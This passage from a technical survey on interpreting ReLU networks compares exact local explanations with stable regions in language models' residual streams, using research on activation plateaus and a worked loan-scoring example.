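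Black and colleagues also scaled a layer's activations up and down while keeping their direction fixed. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero. Scaling up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet it often changed the predicted class. Black and colleagues suggest that large activations can move a long way even when the map applied to them changes little.

Black and colleagues then studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with GELU neurons, and recorded only whether each pre-activation was positive. They used an algorithm to group tokens from a large text collection by the similarity of these patterns. One group consisted of decimal points in numbers, and another of references to figures and tables. Tokens with similar patterns can therefore have similar meanings, although the researchers judged the groups by reading examples. They did not measure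 the distance to the nearest boundary in any of their experiments.

### Stable regions in language models

Other researchers have studied how far an internal activation can move before the model's output changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2 small's residual stream early in the model, at the last of ten tokens, without changing its length. The predicted probabilities for the next token barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial activations with averages and correlations like those of real ones, the output began to change immediately.

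A rotation of 40° is very large compared with an activation region. A neuron with random weights and no bias has a 40/180 chance of changing sign during such a rotation. The model's feed-forward layers have 3,072 neurons each, so if the first layer after the rotation had random weights and no biases, about 680 of its neurons would change sign. The first of these neurons would change sign after about 0.06° on average.

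Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, then took 50 points along the straight line between the two recordings. They inserted each point into the model and measured how far the final residual stream had moved.

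For two prompts with different likely continuations, the output barely changed near either end of the line between them but jumped in the middle. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the line crosses from one stable region into another. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, the jumps were steeper in larger models and later in training.

Similar prompts, such as two that differ only in ending with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues infer from this that both prompts probably lie in one region. A straight line alone is weak evidence for that, because untrained models also give one and they have no stable regions.

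The last layer of the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, has 4,864 gates, which control how much each feed-forward neuron passes on. Hundreds or thousands of these gates had opposite signs at the two ends of the line, although the output typically jumped only once. The true number of sign changes must be higher, because this count omits the other 23 layers and any gate that changed sign and then changed back.

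Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, though a later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence about the size of stable regions as indirect.

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) trace the plateaus mainly to the feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 Large, holding these layers' outputs constant along the line removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper as the number of layers between the inserted activation and the measurement increased.

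Shinkle and Heimersheim also counted sign changes per unit of distance in each feed-forward layer. The density of sign changes rose moderately at the same point as the jump, and did not rise for a pair of prompts without a jump. The edges of stable regions may therefore be places where many neurons change sign close together, much like the gaps between classes in InceptionV1. They illustrate this with individual pairs, so it is uncertain how often it happens.

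### How stable regions differ from activation regions

| | Activation region | Stable region |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Every ReLU neuron's on/off state | The output, approximately |
| Where the distance applies | Usually the network's input | The residual stream at one token of one prompt |
| Edge | An exact, flat surface | A steep but gradual change, whose position depends on a chosen threshold |
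| What holds inside | One affine map, exactly | Little change in output at the points tested |

A large stable region does not extend the range of an exact explanation. The output can change a lot within one activation region if the affine map has large coefficients. A stable region can contain thousands of sign changes if their combined effect on the output is small. If all the coefficients in a stable region are small, their ranking could change repeatedly with little effect on the output.

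Whether this happens is an open question. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the overall size of the feed-forward layers' derivatives peaked at the edges of plateaus, but that measure does not show whether the relative importance of the inputs stays the same across a plateau.

### Stability in different directions

The distance to the edge of a stable region depends on the direction, as it does for an activation region. Heimersheim and Mendel initially found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. They later lost confidence in this comparison, because differences in the baseline could explain much of the effect.

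Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used stricter controls and six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They built directions from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as gender or wealth. They rotated the residual stream towards one concept, another, or a mixture of both, and recorded the angle at which the downstream change crossed a threshold. When they measured the change in next-token probabilities, some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others, so no single threshold suited every direction.

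They summarised the shape of the edge with an exponent p. Once each direction's own sensitivity is adjusted for, a mixture reaches the edge at the same distance as a single direction if p = 2, and has to go further if p is larger. The median p was 2.30 for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and 2.02 for random ones. By their formula, an equal mixture of two concepts must be about 5% larger than a change along either one to reach the edge, compared with 0.3% for random directions. The effect is small, but concept directions gave exponents above 2 in all six models.

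Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that the models suppress small errors while still responding to meaningful changes. They also suggest that the plateaus may arise because the models have learned a general robustness to small changes, or because their layers move unusual activations back towards typical ones.

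## What an exact explanation can claim when its region is small

An exact local explanation is correct for its own input, however small the region is. A small region limits only what the explanation guarantees about other inputs. Whether the explanation is still useful depends on what the reader wants to know and how much the coefficients change in nearby regions.

### Three claims

People can read an exact local explanation as a claim about how the network computed one output, how that output responds to very small changes to the input, or how the network treats similar inputs.

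An image and a loan application show the difference. The image is a digit with the median ℓ₁ radius from Lee and colleagues' network, 0.0053. The loan application is invented. A network scores applicants by their income x, in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.5 ReLU(x) − v ReLU(x − 40.2)

The applicant earns $40,000, so the second neuron is off and the score is 20. The score rises at a rate of 0.5 points per $1,000 of extra income until income reaches $40,200, where the second neuron switches on.

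| Claim | Digit | Loan applicant | Guaranteed in a tiny region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the network computed this output | Pixel values times coefficients, plus the constant, equal the class score | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | Yes |
| How the output responds to very small changes | Exact if one pixel changes by one grey level (0.0039) | A $100 raise adds exactly 0.05 points | Yes, up to the region's edge |
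| How the network treats similar inputs | Unknown for a second scan of the same digit | Unknown for a $2,000 raise | No |

The claim about the computation would hold even if the region contained only one input, but how the sum divides among the input values depends on where zero falls on their scale. If the software subtracted 0.5 from every pixel value, so that black became −0.5 instead of 0, and adjusted the network's biases to match, every coefficient would stay the same. But black pixels with nonzero coefficients would now contribute to the score, which they didn't before.

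### The case for exactness

Chu and colleagues argue that exact explanations are also more consistent than those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of an input. LIME fits a new model for each input, so it can explain two inputs differently even when the network applies the same affine map to both. OpenBox computes that map directly, so it gives both inputs the same explanation. In tests on clothing images, OpenBox's explanations of neighbouring images were more alike than LIME's.

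They also set the highest-ranked pixels of each image to zero. The predictions changed more with OpenBox's ranking than with LIME's. Setting pixels to zero is a large change, so this suggests that an exact explanation can be informative well beyond very small changes.

The networks in this test had unusually large regions, though. They had ten hidden neurons and non-negative, sparse weights, and in both tasks a single region contained more than 98% of the training images. In Lee and colleagues' ordinary network, no two test digits shared a region, so the consistency guarantee would not apply to any pair.

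Monke and colleagues make the stronger claim that such explanations are the ground truth, and they base it on RENTT, a method that converts a network into a decision tree with the same outputs. Each branch tests the state of one neuron, and each leaf holds the affine map for one activation pattern. Monke and colleagues distinguish an input's effect, its coefficient, from its contribution, the coefficient times the input's value. For the loan applicant, the effect of income is 0.5 points per $1,000 and its contribution is 20 points.

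RENTT recovered the right coefficients from networks trained to reproduce simple formulas, including 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃ and |x|. The common methods LIME, SHAP and BreakDown differed from RENTT by more than 150% of the average importance across the datasets.

These tests do not show that an explanation from a tiny region is the ground truth about similar inputs, because each coefficient in them applies over a wide range. The first formula is linear everywhere, and the second has only two linear pieces. Some of the disagreement also comes from different baselines. For |x|, SHAP and BreakDown measured contributions from a baseline output of 0.5 and RENTT from 0, and their results broadly agreed once this was corrected. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that the comparison may favour whichever meaning a researcher prefers.

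The term "ground truth" is therefore justified for the network's affine map at one input. Monke and colleagues leave the distance to the next activation pattern to future work, so RENTT does not yet measure how far that map applies. Its tree also contains only the patterns found in the data, so for networks much larger than the 12-neuron ones they mostly tested, it has the same limitation as OpenBox's catalogue.

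### The case for stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They reason that an explanation can be valid around an input only if it stays roughly constant there. One can also use a stable explanation in place of the network to predict its output on nearby inputs.

They measure the instability of an explanation e at an input x as

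L(x) = the maximum of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂ over inputs x′ within a distance ε of x.

In one test, they searched for a small change to a photograph of a dog that maximized this ratio for a gradient explanation. The network gave the predicted breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, but the two explanations looked very different. Random noise on MNIST digits also changed the explanations considerably while barely affecting the predicted probability. The gradient-based methods were generally more stable than LIME and SHAP.

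The ratio is a poor measure for exact explanations of ReLU networks. It is zero if the whole neighbourhood lies inside one region. Just beyond a region's edge, it equals the jump in the coefficients divided by the distance to that edge, so a negligible jump can make the ratio huge if the edge is close enough.

In the loan network, suppose v is 0.02 and the applicant's income is $2 below the switching point. The ratio is then 0.02/0.002, or 10. If v is 0.45 and the income is $200 below the switching point, the ratio is only 0.45/0.2, or 2.25, even though the income coefficient falls by 90%, compared with 4% in the first case. Comparing coefficients at a fixed, realistic distance would avoid this problem.

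In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the same two researchers treat faithfulness and stability as separate requirements. They design a network that produces its own coefficients θ(x), and they penalise any difference between these coefficients and the output's actual derivatives. A setting controls the trade-off between predictive performance and stability.

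However, when the coefficients apply directly to the inputs, a ReLU network without biases already meets this condition. Its output equals its gradient times its input, and the penalty is zero everywhere except at region edges, no matter how small the regions are. The penalty makes the coefficients match the derivatives at each input, but this alone does not make them apply over a wider range.

An explanation may be unstable because it faithfully describes an unstable model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this possibility with the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, which matters for some images and not for others. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see that noise in the explanation. But if the goal is to study what the images show, the explanation should give the features that the classifier uses consistently, so it may have to be more stable than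 the model.

This is a good defence of exact explanations as reports on single inputs. If a network's coefficients differ between two nearly identical photographs, a method that gives both the same explanation hides the difference. In the loan network with v = 0.45, for example, a $2,000 raise adds an average of 0.095 points per $1,000. That average gives the right total, but the actual coefficient drops from 0.5 to 0.05 at the switching point.

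The defence does not cover claims about similar inputs. A single exact explanation also does not show that the model is unstable. The applicant sees the coefficient of 0.5 but not that it drops to 0.05 after the next $200.

### When a tiny region makes an explanation useless

A small region makes an explanation useless for similar inputs only if the coefficients change materially within realistic changes to the input. The loan network has the same explanation and the same region for any value of v, but the effect of a $2,000 raise depends on v:

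| | v = 0.02 | v = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise that reaches the region's edge | $200 | $200 |
| Income coefficient beyond the edge | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Predicted effect of a $2,000 raise | 1.00 points | 1.00 points |
| Actual effect of a $2,000 raise | 0.964 points | 0.19 points |

With v = 0.02, the explanation is no longer exact but still predicts the effect of the raise well. With v = 0.45, it predicts more than five times the actual effect.

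The same reasoning applies to any ReLU network. Let a be the coefficients at the input, and let a(t) be the coefficients a fraction t of the way along a change δ. The explanation's error is the average of (a(t) − a)·δ along the path, so

error ≤ (largest ‖a(t) − a‖* along the path) × ‖δ‖.

The number of regions along the path does not appear in this bound. A path could cross thousands of regions with little error if their coefficients were all nearly the same. For the $2,000 raise, the bound is 0.04 points when v = 0.02 and 0.9 points when v = 0.45, close to the actual errors of 0.036 and 0.81.

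For digits, the earlier estimate was that noise of one grey level usually moves the image out of the region where the explanation is exact, but barely changes the direction of the coefficients. If that is right, a tiny region is not enough reason to dismiss the explanation. The pixel rankings that Ghorbani and colleagues tested on photographs were much less stable, so an explanation that depends on such a ranking can fail under small random changes.

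### Reporting the range

The simplest remedy is to report the region radius or a directional reach with each explanation. For the loan applicant, a lender could state that the income coefficient is exact for any income from zero to $40,200. The region radius alone would suggest that it is exact only within $200 of the applicant's income.

With several inputs, the radius also depends on how the software scales dollars against years of age. Giving each input's reach separately avoids this, because each reach is in that input's own units. But these reaches apply only when one input changes at a time, so they guarantee nothing about a raise combined with a new debt.

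Reporting the range keeps the explanation exact and does not change the network, but it gives no information about what happens beyond the edge. The range would be $200 for both values of v. Also reporting how much the coefficients jump at the nearest edge would distinguish the two cases, but would not describe later edges.

### Certifying a range with a tolerance

An explanation can hold over a much larger range if the applicant accepts a small error. It stays within 0.04 points for raises of up to $2,200 when v = 0.02, but only up to $289 when v = 0.45. Unlike the region radius, this range depends on how much the coefficients change.

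Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, estimate such ranges using only a model's outputs. They define the fidelity of an explanation at another input x′ as

fidelity = 1 − |model's output at x′ − explanation's prediction at x′|.

A trust region is the largest ℓ∞ ball around the original input in which fidelity stays above a chosen threshold. The method searches for it as follows:

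1. Choose a candidate ball around the input.
2. Query the model at up to Q points inside the candidate but outside the largest ball certified so far.
3. If every point meets the threshold, certify the candidate and try a larger one. If any point fails, try a size halfway between the candidate and the last certified ball.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then return the largest certified ball.

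The simplest version chooses the points uniformly at random. An adaptive version concentrates on areas where it has already found low fidelity, and it worked best with tens of thousands of inputs. For a ReLU network, the search could start from the ℓ∞ region radius, because an exact explanation has no error within that radius.

The guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose the lowest fidelity in a candidate is at least ε below the threshold, and let F be the fraction of the sampled space where fidelity is within ε of that lowest value. With uniform sampling, the method wrongly certifies the candidate only if all Q points miss this part of the space, which happens with probability at most e^(−QF).

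With 1,000 queries, this limit is about 0.00005 if F is 1%, but 0.999 if F is one in a million. The method can therefore miss rare failures, such as those an attacker would look for. F is unknown in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they sampled.

The test of the method used credit data with 23 features per applicant and a model made of decision trees instead of a ReLU network. LIME's trust regions were typically much larger than SHAP's, although SHAP usually matched the model's output exactly at the original input and LIME often did not. For one applicant, LIME's fidelity was 0.87 at the applicant's own record, but its explanation applied over a wider range than SHAP's.

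These tests used a threshold of 0.75, which allows an error of 0.25. An explanation could therefore predict 0.6 where the model outputs 0.35, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would make opposite decisions from those two numbers. A useful certificate for loans would need a much stricter threshold, which would make its range smaller.

Certifying an explanation's predictions does not certify its coefficients. Dhurandhar and colleagues computed new LIME explanations for applicants inside and outside a trust region. On average, the explanations for applicants inside it shared 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, only somewhat more than the 77% for applicants outside.

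### Merging regions into regimes

REALM, Cheng and colleagues' method for forming regimes, first trains a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deeper one. It then groups the activation patterns of this smaller network into 10 to 150 regimes, depending on the dataset, and fits a linear model in each. A second linear model, the explanatory gate, shows which features place an input in its regime.

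The regimes can be easy to recognise. On MNIST, one regime contained strongly slanted 1s and another contained thin, upright 1s. Many inputs share each explanation, which makes cases easier to compare.

The loss in accuracy depends on the task. REALM nearly matched the deep network on MNIST, but its typical error was 18% higher for Californian house prices and 59% higher for hourly bicycle rentals.

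Merging regions also leaves boundaries where an explanation can change abruptly. In the housing data, greater house age raised the predicted price in one regime (coefficient 0.74) and lowered it in another (−0.33). Using more regimes can improve the fit but makes it easier for noise to move an input across a boundary. In Cheng and colleagues' simplified analysis, the guarantee against noise is meaningful only if the input is at least a minimum distance from the boundary. That minimum grows with √(log(K − 1)), where K is the number of regimes, so it is about 50% larger with 150 regimes than with 10.

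REALM's largest drawback is that its coefficients do not belong to the original network. Its linear models learn mainly from the true outcomes in the data, and the reported accuracy measures how well they predict those outcomes, not how often they agree with the original network. If a lender used the original network to refuse a loan, REALM's coefficients could describe which applicants tend to repay without showing why the network refused this applicant.
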